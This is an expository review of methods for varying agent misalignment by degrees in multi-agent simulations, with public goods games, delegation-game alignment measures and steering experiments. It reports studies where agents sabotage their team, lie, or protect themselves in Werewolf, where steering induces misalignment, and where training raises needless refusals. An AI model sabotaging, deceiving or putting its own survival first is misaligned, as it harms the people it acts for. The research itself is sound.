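# Varying agent misalignment by degrees in multi-agent simulations

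## Agents, social dilemmas and experimental factors

A multi-agent simulation is a computer experiment in which several AI agents act in a shared environment and each agent's gains depend on what the others do. Researchers use these simulations to study cooperation, conflict and collective failure. Some simulations compare well-behaved agents with badly behaved ones. Others vary misalignment, the gap between what an agent pursues and what a specified party wants it to pursue, in steps. Researchers can then compare the effect of a slight or severe deviation with the effect of a change in the game itself, such as a different payoff, a larger group or another starting position.

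### Two kinds of agent

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as something that performs actions, observes their effects and adapts to the feedback. The simulations discussed here use two kinds of agent.

At each step, a reinforcement-learning agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that rates the result. Over many repetitions, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the function that maps states to actions, so that well-rewarded actions become more frequent. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses a multi-agent setup in which each agent learns its own policy to maximise its own expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Because training pushes an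 agent towards whatever its reward formula contains, an experimenter can change the agent's goal by changing the formula.

A poor collective outcome can come from weak learning as well as from bad goals. In a mushroom-gathering game that Willis and colleagues tested, agents trained in the ordinary way settled on a selfish crop, although each would have earned more from a crop that also benefited the others. The reward from the better crop arrived many steps after the action that caused it, and the algorithm did not learn to connect the two.

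A language-model agent acts by generating text from a prompt. Van Duijn and colleagues describe it as a large language model plus a harness, the ordinary code that writes the prompt, reads the answer and carries out the action. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) use a typical procedure in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. In every round, the harness sends the model a prompt that describes a criminal interrogation, lists the possible penalties, names two options and recounts the earlier rounds. The model replies in free text, and a parser searches the reply for the chosen option. If the parser finds none, the harness prompts the model up to twice more, and records the uncooperative choice if those attempts also fail.

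The payoffs in such an experiment reach the model only as words and numbers in the prompt, and the game does not retrain it. The model also has dispositions from its earlier training. Reviewing experiments on older models, van Duijn and colleagues report that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people typically do and forgave occasional betrayals, whereas GPT-4 stopped cooperating for good after a single betrayal. An unmodified language model has no obvious starting point comparable to the pure self-interest of a reinforcement-learning agent rewarded only for its own gains.

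### Equilibria and dilemmas

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard small example of a game in which players who each act in their own interest all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In the version that Han and colleagues use, two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and each wants the smallest penalty. Each receives a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 0 and the cooperator 10. Whatever the other player does, defecting brings a smaller penalty (0 instead of 2 against a cooperator, 6 instead of 10 against a defector). Two players who reason this way therefore receive 6 each, when they could have received 2 each by cooperating.

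Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game, meaning the only outcome in which neither player would gain by changing its own move alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) shows that this holds for any game with the same ranking of payoffs. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could do better by defecting.

When the same players meet repeatedly, a move can reward or punish earlier moves. If the game has no fixed end, cooperating until the other player defects, and defecting ever after, can also form an equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this point to John Nash's comments on a 1950 experiment. The number of rounds, and whether the agents know it, can therefore change the outcome.

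The prisoner's dilemma is a social dilemma, a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. Willis and colleagues give three conditions for a social dilemma. First, the total payoff of all players is higher when any one agent cooperates than when it defects. Second, each agent would get a higher payoff by defecting in at least some situations. Third, every agent prefers universal cooperation to universal defection. The total payoff is a measure of collective welfare that weighs every player's payoff equally.

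### A four-player example

A public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Suppose that four players each hold 1 unit and that each may put any part of it into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by k = 1.6 and divides the result equally among all four, whether or not they contributed. If player i contributes cᵢ, its payoff is

payoff to i = 1 − cᵢ + (1.6 / 4) × (c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄)

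A player who contributes its whole unit gives up 1 and gets back 1.6 / 4 = 0.4, a private loss of 0.6. The other three players receive 0.4 each, or 1.2 together. The group turns 1 unit into 1.6, a gain of 0.6.

| Other players who contribute | Payoff for keeping the unit | Payoff for contributing it | Group total if the player keeps | Group total if the player contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
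| 1 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 5.8 | 6.4 |

In every row, a player who keeps the endowment earns 0.6 more than by contributing it, but reduces the group's total by 0.6. A selfish player therefore does best by contributing nothing, whatever the others do. The only equilibrium of a single round leaves everyone with 1.0, although each would have earned 1.6 if all had contributed. *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* put people in the same position, in groups of four men who each held 20 money units, with the same multiplier. Full contribution would have earned each man 32 units, while a lone free-rider would have earned 44 and the three contributors 24 each. These payoffs are twenty times those in the table.

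The dilemma exists because the multiplier, k, lies between 1 and the number of players, n. If k were below 1, contributing would shrink the group's total. If k were above n (4 in a four-player game), each contributed unit would return more than one unit to its giver, and self-interested players would contribute everything. A contributed unit returns k / n to its giver, so group size matters as well as the multiplier. With k held at 1.6, the giver gets back 0.8 in a group of two and 0.2 in a group of eight, while the group's net gain stays at 0.6 per unit.

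### Factors, main effects and interactions

The terms for comparing such influences come from the design of experiments. *Process Improvement*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute NIST, defines a factor as an input that the investigator manipulates to change the output. A factor's values are its levels, and the measured output is the response. In the public goods game, k could be a factor with the levels 1.6 and 3.2, and the average contribution could be the response. Two factors are crossed when every level of one occurs with every level of the other, and a full factorial design crosses all the factors.

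In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had groups of ten players play a public goods game. They crossed three language models, three numbers of pre-programmed bots that always contributed everything (none, one or two per group), two rules on whether players saw each other's contributions, and two statements about when the game would end. They ran each of the 36 combinations three times, for a total of 108 games.

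A crossed design lets the researcher separate main effects from interactions. The main effect of a factor is the change in the response when that factor changes, averaged over the levels of the other factors. An interaction occurs when the effect of one factor depends on the level of another.

The four-player game shows why the distinction matters. Suppose agents maximise either their own payoff or the group's total, and the multiplier is either 1.6 or 4.8. Group-minded agents contribute everything at both multipliers. Selfish agents contribute nothing at 1.6 but everything at 4.8, where each unit contributed returns 1.2 units to the contributor. Changing the agents' goal from selfish to group-minded therefore raises contributions by a full unit at the low multiplier and by nothing at the high one. The main effect of the goal is the average, half a unit, which matches the change at neither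 multiplier. The main effect of the multiplier is also half a unit, so comparing only main effects would make the agents and the game seem equally important and miss that the effect of each depends on the other.

In language-model agents, the effect of an assigned disposition can depend on the size of the payoffs. Han and colleagues multiplied all the penalties in their prisoner's dilemma by ten different constants, from 0.01 to 1,000, which leaves the strategic structure of the game unchanged. They also told each agent either that it was cooperative or that it was selfish. At the smallest scales, where no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more when told that they were selfish. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when told that they were cooperative. A study that tested only one scale could therefore have reached either conclusion about those two models, depending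 on the scale it used, and an average over all ten would have hidden the reversal.

### Why misalignment needs more than two levels

One reason to vary agents and games together is that collective behaviour "cannot be reliably inferred solely from the individual agents", as *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) puts it. Even agents that each pursue their own objective competently can produce an inefficient or unstable whole. Knowing that an agent is slightly misaligned is therefore not enough to predict its effect on the group. The effect may be too small to distinguish from normal variation in play, or it may be more damaging than that of a harsher payoff.

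The dominant influence seems to vary between settings. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), groups searched a landscape for its highest point, and the type of agent mattered far more than the shape of the network connecting them. Final payoffs were 97 to 100 for two conventional optimisation algorithms and 84 to 91 for the default language model, with only small differences between networks. These agents differed in competence, though, and the result doesn't show how agents' goals affect outcomes.

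Willis and colleagues studied a harvesting game in which apples stop regrowing once agents strip a patch bare. When agents were rewarded only for their own harvest, the outcome depended on group size. Groups of two to four kept the apples growing, while groups of five to seven exhausted them under the same reward formula.

Starting conditions and the surrounding population can also affect how agents behave. *Emergence World* (2026), a platform on which language-model agents interact for weeks of simulated activity, produced runs in which small first-day differences in tool use and communication grew into qualitatively different behaviour by the second week. Some agents that kept to the rules among copies of the same model behaved differently after long contact with other models.

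A factorial design can include misalignment as a two-level factor, aligned or misaligned, but this shows only that the two chosen extremes differ. It doesn't show whether a tenth of the deviation would cause a tenth of the harm, nearly all of it or none. Studies often vary game parameters more finely. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) varied the multiplier in a three-player public goods game over 1.1, 2.0 and 2.9, so players got back about 0.37, 0.67 or 0.97 of each unit they contributed. Han and colleagues used ten levels for the payoffs but only two for the agents' stated character.

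The number of levels tested limits the shapes an experiment can reveal. NIST's *Response surface designs* explains that two levels are enough if the response follows a straight line, but a simple curve requires at least three and a more complicated one at least four. The four-player game has a sharper bend than either curve. If the players exchange part of their rewards, contributing benefits a player only when each keeps less than 0.4 of its own reward. Testing only the lowest and highest shares would show a large effect but not where it occurs.

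Adding levels to each factor increases the number of runs required. With three levels each, two factors give nine combinations, four give 81 and six give 729, before any repetition. NIST calls the number of runs in such designs prohibitive. The comparison also depends on how far apart the experimenter sets each factor's levels.

With enough levels of misalignment, a researcher can estimate how large a change in the agents has the same effect as a given change in the rules. Hu and colleagues came close to making this comparison. In their baseline condition, the share of wealth that agents invested fell by about 3 percentage points a round. Adding one always-contributing bot to the group of ten offset nearly all of that decline, as did making every contribution public. However, their factor counts bots with a fixed character, so it can't represent an agent that is somewhat less generous than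 its neighbours.

Experimenters can vary misalignment by degrees in four ways. In reinforcement learning, they can change the reward weights, which set how much other agents' payoffs count in the reward an agent learns to maximise. Some researchers express these weights as an angle called social value orientation. Experimenters can also fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on chosen examples, and vary the share of those examples that are harmful or wrong. A third method, activation steering, adds a direction associated with some trait to the numbers a language model computes internally as it generates text, multiplied by a coefficient that sets the strength. Experimenters can also state a value in the prompt and tell the agent how strongly to hold it.

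## Aligned with whom: the principal, the other agents or everyone together

An agent can be well aligned by one standard and badly aligned by another. Suppose that each player in the four-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6 is an AI agent acting for a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. If one principal wants as much as possible for itself, its agent does exactly what that principal wants by keeping the whole endowment, although this leaves the other three players, and the group as a whole, worse off.

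Alignment fidelity is how closely what an agent pursues matches a stated reference, so it is undefined until someone names the reference. The usual candidates are the principal's interests, the other agents' interests and collective welfare, which is the total of all payoffs, including the agent's own. An agent can help the others and still lower the total. If the multiplier were 0.8, each unit contributed would bring the other three players 0.6 between them, but the giver would lose 0.8, so the total would fall by 0.2.

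### Direct and social alignment

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish alignment with the principal from alignment with society. An AI system has direct alignment when its goals are consistent with its operator's, regardless of its effects on others. It has social alignment when its goals are consistent with society's, counting the welfare of everyone it affects. The two differ because of externalities, which are effects on people who neither agreed to them nor are compensated for them.

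One of their examples is a developer who builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, and finds that it also increases political polarisation. If this dismays the developer, direct alignment has failed, because the goal he gave the system was narrower than what he wanted. If he accepts it and carries on, the same software with the same effects is directly aligned but socially misaligned.

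Social alignment assumes that society has preferences to align with. Korinek and Balwit cite Kenneth Arrow's proof that no general method, except letting one person dictate, turns individual preferences into a complete and consistent social ranking. They therefore use a partial ranking, and call a system socially aligned if it respects the rankings on which society broadly agrees. In simulations, experimenters usually avoid the problem by adding up the players' numerical payoffs, which assumes that a unit is worth the same to every player.

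### Faithful delegates and poor collective outcomes

Recent experiments with language models show that an agent can do what its principal wants and still make the group worse off. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three models to write strategies for social dilemmas on behalf of users who wanted either a selfish or a collective approach. The models mostly followed these instructions. In a public goods game, strategies that GPT-5.4 Mini wrote under the collective instruction cooperated 67% of the time, compared with 9% under the selfish one. Welfare fell as the selfish share of a group grew, and groups made up mostly of GPT's selfish strategies came close to the lowest welfare the game allows.

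An agent given the collective instruction can still fail to maximise the group's total payoff. In a game where a group avoids disaster if half its members contribute, any further contribution is wasted. Groups did best when only about half the strategies were collective, and they contributed too much when more were.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 business tasks to single agents and to teams built from the same model, then scored the results on the client's business goal and on the developer's published rules of behaviour. The teams did better on the client's goal but worse on the rules, so a single alignment score could not show both results. For Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on a seven-point ethics scale, and 2.27 points higher when the researchers excluded all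 refusals.

Another benchmark, *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), isolates loyalty to the principal. It tested 13 frontier models that represented one person in dealings with others, some of whom pushed back. Helping whoever is speaking is sensible for a chatbot, but in this setting it is disloyal to the person the model represents. Prompting and training reduced harmful leaks, but both also increased unnecessary refusals.

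None of this shows that perfectly aligned agents cause collective harm. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that studies of aligned agents that go wrong in groups define alignment differently, and that none of them shows its agents were fully aligned before they began to interact. Settling the question requires a model in which individual alignment can be exactly 1.

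### Delegation games

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) describes games in which each principal has one agent and only the agents act. The agent game lists what each outcome is worth to the agents, and the principal game lists what it is worth to the principals.

Comparing the two requires some care, because the same preferences can appear as different numbers. If an agent's payoffs are ten times its principal's plus five, the two agree about everything, yet subtracting one list from the other would suggest a large conflict. Sourbut and colleagues therefore normalise each player's payoffs u. They subtract a central value c, then divide by the size m of what remains:

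normalised u = (u − c) / m(u − c)

Here m is a norm, a rule that gives a list of numbers a single length. After this step, two lists match exactly when they express the same preferences. Individual alignment (IA) is then

IA = 1 − ½ × m(principal's normalised u − agent's normalised u)

Identical preferences give 1 and opposite preferences give 0.

Collective alignment (CA) compares the agents with one another. The formula uses a hypothetical agent that cares only about the total of all the agents' payoffs, and measures the distance between each real agent's normalised payoffs and those of this hypothetical agent. CA is 1 minus the weighted average of these distances, with more weight on agents that have stronger preferences (a larger m). It reaches 1 only when all the agents want the same thing.

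Two further measures describe how well the agents play. Individual capability is how close an agent comes to its best available reply to the others. Collective capability (CC) is how far the agents improve on the worst equilibrium, whether by communicating, making commitments or any other means. Sourbut and colleagues prove that any three of the four measures can stay fixed while the fourth takes any value from 0 to 1, so in principle an experimenter could use all four as factors in a factorial design.

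### Two vehicles and two routes

In the worked example, two self-driving vehicles each choose between the autobahn (A) and the beachfront (B) for their passengers. The vehicles prefer speed, comfort and not sharing a road, while the passengers have different preferences.

| Vehicle 1, vehicle 2 | Vehicles' payoffs | Passengers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| A, B | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
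| B, A | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| B, B | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, Sourbut and colleagues take the midpoint of each player's payoffs as the centre and the largest deviation from it as the size. Vehicle 1's payoffs have a midpoint of 3 and a largest deviation of 3, so they become, reading down the table, 0, 1, −⅓ and −1. Passenger 1's have a midpoint of 3 and a largest deviation of 1, so they become −1, 0, 1 and 0. The largest gap between the two lists is 4/3, in the third row, so IA is 1 − ½ × 4/3 = 1/3. For the second pair, the largest gap is 1/3, so IA is 5/6.

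The vehicles' normalised payoffs average 0, ⅓, ⅓ and −1. Each vehicle's payoff differs from that average by at most 2/3, so their CA is 1/3. The same formula gives the passengers a higher CA, 5/8, because the third row is the best outcome for both of them, whereas each vehicle does best when it has the autobahn to itself.

These values depend on the choice of norm. In their experiments, Sourbut and colleagues subtract the mean and divide by the Euclidean length, which changes the vehicles' IA scores from 0.33 and 0.83 to about 0.24 and 0.90. The ranking stays the same, but a score of 0.8 in one study may not mean the same as 0.8 in a study that uses a different norm.

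Each vehicle does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it, and the passengers receive 5 in total when they could have had 10. If each vehicle instead adopted its passenger's preferences exactly, the second and third rows would both be equilibria, because neither vehicle could gain by switching alone. The passengers would get 6 in total in the second row and 10 in the third. Perfect individual alignment does not determine which one occurs.

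### What limits the principals' losses

The main theorem puts a ceiling on the principals' welfare regret, the gap between the best average payoff they could have had and the one they get. With n principals,

regret ≤ (4K/n) × Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r* × [(w₀ − wₑ) + (1 − CC)(w★ − w₀)] + R

The first term measures the loss from unfaithful agents by adding up each agent's shortfall from perfect individual alignment, weighted by m̂ᵢ, the strength of its principal's preferences. K is a constant that converts distances in the chosen norm into payoff differences.

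The terms in square brackets are the agents' own losses. w₀ is their average payoff in the worst equilibrium, and wₑ is what they might get if individual mistakes leave them below it. w★ is the best average they could reach, so (1 − CC)(w★ − w₀) is the part of the possible improvement that they fail to achieve together. The factor r* converts the agents' payoff units into the principals'.

The remainder R accounts for unequal conversion rates. Sacrificing one agent to help another may raise the agents' total welfare while hurting a principal who cares strongly about the outcome. R can be set to zero when every pair has the same rate, or when collective alignment (CA) is 1. Apart from this, CA appears in a separate result, which limits how far the best achievable welfare can fall below the ideal in which every player gets its favourite outcome at once.

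In this game, the theorem's ceiling on regret is correct but too high to be useful. When both vehicles take the autobahn, the first term is 2.33 per passenger and the other terms add up to 1.33, which gives a ceiling of 3.67 after rounding. The actual regret is 2.5, and even the worst row of the table has a regret of only 3.5, so the ceiling doesn't rule out any of the outcomes.

The theorem shows that setting every IA to 1 removes only the first term. Two of the paper's lemmas show how large the rest can be. Lemma 2 uses a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs from 0 to 1, in which mutual cooperation gives each player, for example, 0.95 and mutual defection gives each 0.05. Faithful, competent agents of self-interested principals defect, and the loss is 90% of the payoff range. Moving the two numbers closer to 1 and 0 brings the loss as close to 100% as one likes.

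Lemma 4 uses the traveller's dilemma to show that principals can lose welfare even when they are barely at odds with each other. Two players each name an amount, and both receive roughly the lower one, with a small bonus for the lower claim and a small penalty for the higher. Each player always gains by undercutting the other by one step, so in the only equilibrium both name the lowest amount. As the number of possible claims grows, the bonus shrinks relative to the amounts at stake and the players' preferences become almost identical, so CA approaches 1. The share of welfare lost also approaches 1, because the agents lack the collective capability to hold each other to a high claim.

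### Varying one measure at a time

Sourbut and colleagues also varied one measure from 0 to 1 while holding the others at 0.9. At each step they generated 25 random delegation games with about ten outcomes each, found the outcomes consistent with the agents' capabilities, and averaged the principals' welfare over those outcomes.

Welfare rose with all four measures. The researchers conclude that alignment mattered more than capability in these games, where coordination is fairly easy. They cite the gentler slope of the welfare curve as IA rises, and the upper limit CA places on welfare when everything else is nearly ideal. The limit is better support for the conclusion than the slope, which is puzzling evidence because a gentler slope ordinarily means a weaker effect per step.

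Further runs used games of 10, 100 and 1,000 outcomes and fixed the other measures at values from 0 to 1. The upward trends persisted, although the theoretical bounds became looser in larger games and when the fixed measures were low.

The payoffs in these games are random numbers, adjusted until they produce the required alignment scores. Few such games will have the structure of a social dilemma, so the average slopes are weak evidence about a public goods game. The sweep considers only pure strategies, in which agents don't randomise their choices, and involves no trained or prompted agents. The researchers set alignment directly in the payoff table, whereas someone working with a real agent has to change its disposition and then check that it changed.

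### A score for a whole population

*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) scores misalignment as the probability that two randomly chosen members of a population want incompatible things. The score does not depend on principals or outcomes.

For each problem area, every pair of goals gets a conflict value from 0 (fully compatible) to 1 (mutually exclusive), and every agent gets a weight from 0 to 1 for how much it cares about the area. The score for an area is the average, over all pairs, of the conflict value times the geometric mean of the two agents' weights. The overall score is the average of the area scores.

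One of their cases involves a shop's customer, the retailer and its recommender system. For groceries, every pair has a conflict value of 0.1, and the score is 0.09. For household goods, where the system pushes impulse purchases that the customer wants to avoid, the score is 0.42. The overall score is 0.26. The same three parties can be close to aligned in one area and much less aligned in another, which a single overall label of "aligned" or "misaligned" would not show.

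The household score still averages over relationships that a study of delegation would keep separate. The recommender's conflict value is 0.3 with the retailer that runs it and 0.9 with the customer. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, its direct alignment is fairly good, and the larger conflict is with the customer, a third party. Kierans and colleagues also leave out power relations and any benefit that one agent's goals might bring another.

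In social dilemmas, the misalignment score also depends on how the researcher describes the players' goals. The measure treats agents with the same goal as having no conflict, so four selfish players in the public goods game score 0 if they are all recorded as holding the goal "maximise one's own payoff". If the researcher instead records a separate goal for each player's payoff and treats the four goals as mutually exclusive, the population scores 1 at full weights, even though the behaviour and losses are identical. Delegation games avoid this problem by comparing how players value each outcome.

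### A changed objective in an unchanged role

Werewolf, a party game about hidden identities, is harder to fit to any of these references. In *Even More Deception* (Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues, 2026), eight language-model agents played it. Two were werewolves, who remove a player each night. The other six were four ordinary villagers, a seer who learns one player's role each night, and a doctor who protects one player each night. These six win by voting out both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they equal the remaining players in number.

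The researchers changed one player's objective but kept its role and powers the same. A benevolent player tried to win for its team, an individualistic player tried only to stay alive, and a malevolent player tried to make its own team lose. They tested four models and ran 30 games for each combination of model, role and objective, reusing many of the ordinary games across roles.

With every player benevolent, the village won 70.75% of games on average. A single individualist on the village side lowered that by 13.75 percentage points on average, and by 37 in the worst case. Most of these drops could be chance, because each combination of model and role was tested in only 30 games and the drop was statistically significant in just one of the twelve village-side combinations. A malevolent player on the village side caused a statistically significant drop in all twelve. The largest, 57 points,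 came from a malevolent seer, whose knowledge of other players' roles makes its lies credible.

The win rates roughly fit a single scale of misalignment with the three objectives as steps, but the doctor's behaviour doesn't. With Qwen 3.5, benevolent doctors protected themselves 5.7% of the time, malevolent ones 17.1% and individualistic ones 38.0%. The other three models showed the same order. Self-preservation and sabotage are different kinds of deviation, and a doctor can show much of one and little of the other.

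How much an objective reduces an agent's alignment with its team also depends on the agent's role. An instruction to care only about surviving turns a doctor against its team, but it leaves a werewolf largely aligned with its team, because the werewolf still needs the team to win.

This game has no principal outside it. The nearest equivalent is the objective that comes with each role, and by that standard a loyal werewolf is fully aligned when it deceives the village. Collective welfare gives a conflicting answer. If each member of the winning team gains one point, a village victory is worth six points and a werewolf victory two, so a loyal werewolf works against the total and a traitor among the werewolves helps raise it. Korinek and Balwit's approach of assessing social alignment within spheres offers a way to resolve this conflict. Two competing companies may harm each other while each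 serves its own stakeholders and follows rules that society accepts. Likewise, a werewolf's deception is aligned at the level of its team and permitted by the rules of the game, whereas an individualistic doctor fails its own team.

When Fauchard and colleagues described the possible deviations and asked players whether anyone was pursuing one, the unaltered players answered "no" over 90% of the time. Individualists didn't survive significantly more often, so their teams did worse without the individualists achieving what they had been told to pursue.

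### When a simulation has no principals

Many simulations give agents payoffs and a degree of selfishness, but no principals. The experimenter may make reinforcement-learning agents exchange part of their rewards, or prompt language models to be selfish. Either way, it isn't obvious which kind of alignment has changed.

We can use the measures from delegation games to answer this question for the four-player pool with a multiplier of 1.6. We assume each player contributes all or nothing, so there are 16 possible outcomes. Each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and splits the rest equally among the other three. The first three rows below use the IA formula, with the mean and Euclidean length, to compare the agent's resulting objective with a reference. The last row is CA, which compares the four agents' objectives with one another.

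| Reference | s = 1 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own payoff in the game | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| The other three players' payoffs | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| The total of all four payoffs | 0.42 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| The agents' objectives compared (CA) | 0.06 | 0.31 | 1.00 |

Lowering s from 1 to 0.25 makes an agent less faithful to a principal who wants the agent's own payoff, and more faithful to one who wants the group to do well. Individual alignment is undefined without a stated principal, and only the last three rows describe anything in the simulation. Even those rows give different values. At s = 0.25 the agent is perfectly aligned with the total payoff, but its alignment with the other players' payoffs is only 0.63 because it still counts its own.

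None of these scores measures behaviour. Alignment with the total rises from 0.42 at s = 1 to 0.63 at s = 0.5, but the agents contribute nothing at either setting because they gain from contributing only when s is below 0.4.

How to interpret an agent's selfish play therefore depends on whether someone asked for it. In the 2026 experiment by Willis, Zhao and colleagues, the prompt stands in for a user's wishes, so a strategy that free-rides under the selfish instruction is faithful to the user. Under a reward-exchange rule, no user has expressed a wish, so free-riding goes against only the interests of the other agents and the group.

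## What it takes for a lever to be graded and for two levers to be comparable

When an agent in the four-player public goods game keeps half of its reward instead of all of it, its objective changes but it still contributes nothing. Smooth changes in a lever, the intervention that makes an agent more or less aligned, can therefore leave the outcome unchanged or make it jump. Finding out why requires three separate numbers. The nominal setting is the number the experimenter sets, such as a reward weight, a share of training data or a steering coefficient. The effective setting is the resulting change in the agent's disposition, measured separately from the outcome. The outcome is what happens in the game, such as the cooperation rate or collective welfare.

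### From the setting to the outcome

An experiment on risk-taking shows how far the three can diverge. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, used prompts to make copies of Llama-3.3-70B more or less willing to take risks. Each agent repeatedly chose among nine locations. Location x paid x² points, but a predator's attack, which was more likely at higher locations, cost 10 points instead. The agents had to learn the odds over 120 rounds. The researchers then fitted a number, θ, to each agent's choices:

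value of location x = (chance of safety) × (x²)^θ − (chance of attack) × 10^θ

An agent with θ = 1 tries to maximise its average points. Lower values mean caution and higher values mean an appetite for risk, so θ serves as the effective setting. The table gives averages for five of the prompts, with 50 agents per prompt. The learning rate, also fitted, describes how strongly an agent revises its estimate of the danger after each round.

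| What the prompt tells the agent | θ | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Intends to take the safe option | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Leans towards the safer option | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Weighs risk and safety about equally | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Leans towards the bolder option | 1.40 | 0.45 |
| Intends to take the bold, high-reward option | 1.46 | 0.12 |

θ rises by 0, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.07 from one prompt to the next, although the five prompts look evenly spaced. Both cautious prompts made every agent stay at location 1 in every round. The small final increase may come partly from the fitting procedure, which capped θ at 1.5.

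A prompt's wording can also be a poor guide to its effect. Another prompt told agents to seek the highest average payoff and to weigh gains and losses evenly, which describes θ = 1, but the fitted value was 0.33. Okada and colleagues used this prompt as their risk-averse profile in the main experiment.

The main experiment also used the third and fourth prompts in the table. Across the three profiles, θ rose by 0.37 and then by 0.70. The average reward when agents played alone rose from 7.7 to 12.1 and then to 14.7 points per round, so the larger change in disposition brought the smaller gain. The share of rounds that ended in an attack rose from 15% to 27% and then to 58%, and the second increase was the larger one. The response curves, which plot each outcome against the setting, therefore bend in opposite directions for the same agents.

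The same numerical setting can steer a model more strongly at one point than at another. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) applied the same steering coefficients at different layers, the successive stages of a language model's computation. In one model, the internal activations were about 2.5 times as large at layer 24 as at layer 22. Because the method scales its push to the size of the activations, the same coefficients pushed about 2.5 times as hard at layer 24, and the output became incoherent.

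### Manipulation checks

A manipulation check is a separate measurement showing that a lever changed the disposition it was meant to change. *How do manipulation checks interfere with the inference of causal relationships?* describes a stricter version that also verifies that other attributes stayed the same. Fitting θ to agents that play alone, before pairing them, is a check of the first kind.

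Researchers often skip this step. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* cites an analysis of 348 manipulations in social psychology, of which 48% had no support beyond looking plausible and a third included a check. Among agent studies, *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust* (2025) tested how well its prompts controlled a model's values before running the simulation.

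Most manipulation checks on people are verbal questions. Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018) warn in *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* that asking the question can itself change behaviour. A language model that has just described itself as selfish may have that answer in its prompt for the rest of the game. Experimenters can avoid this by questioning one copy of the agent and letting another copy play.

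A model's correct answer about a user's preferences may be weak evidence of how it will choose for that user. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, asked models to choose between two investment funds on behalf of a user with a stated appetite for risk and no colour preference. The fund brochures carried colour labels that the prompt described as random. Switching the user from low to high risk appetite raised the probability of choosing the riskier fund by 95 percentage points when that fund had a vivid label, but by only 69.5 points when the labels were swapped. Two of the five models reported the user's neutrality about colour at least 97% of the time, yet the labels still had a large effect on their choices.

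A lever that changes what an agent says but not what it chooses would pass a check based on a questionnaire. In a game where only moves affect payoffs, such a lever does not change behaviour. If agents can send messages, it is less clear whether the lever changes behaviour, because a changed message is itself an action and may alter what other agents do. The check should measure the kind of behaviour that matters in the game, for both prompted and steered models.

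### Four tests for a graded lever

A graded lever moves the response in one direction as its nominal setting rises. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) steered Llama 2-7B-Chat at seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. The thesis plots the model's average preference for the target answer against the multiplier and uses the slope of the best-fitting line as a score. It also counts the test questions on which steering pushed the model the wrong way, because the average can rise while some responses fall.

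A fitted slope can hide that a lever works in only one direction. Suppose negative multipliers do nothing, while positive ones raise the preference by one unit per unit of multiplier. This lever is graded only above zero, but a straight line through Braun's seven multipliers would have a slope of 0.5, which is wrong on both sides of zero. A lever can also look one-sided because of the baseline, since an agent that already cooperates in every run can't cooperate more when prompted to. A game with a stronger incentive to defect might reveal the prompt's effect.

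Adjacent levels must also differ by more than noise. The 95% confidence intervals for the two boldest prompts in the table overlap (1.34 to 1.45 and 1.42 to 1.51), and Okada and colleagues dropped one as indistinguishable from the other. Some noise comes from wording, and extra runs won't average it away. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, described the same payoff-maximising character both in plain prose and in a bulleted list. In a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same model, the cooperation rate differed between the formats by 76 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and about 1 point for DeepSeek-V3.2. An experimenter who varies the stated intensity of a value should therefore try several wordings at each level. Relying on earlier validation, as *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) did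 for its high and low personality prompts, is also risky when the model is new.

The lever needs a usable range between having no effect and breaking the agent. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steered Qwen3.5-27B on 313 test prompts. At strength 1, every response was coherent but only one met the criterion for misalignment. The share of coherent responses fell to 20% at strength 3 and 1% at strength 5. Any usable range for this model and method must therefore lie mostly between strengths 1 and 3.

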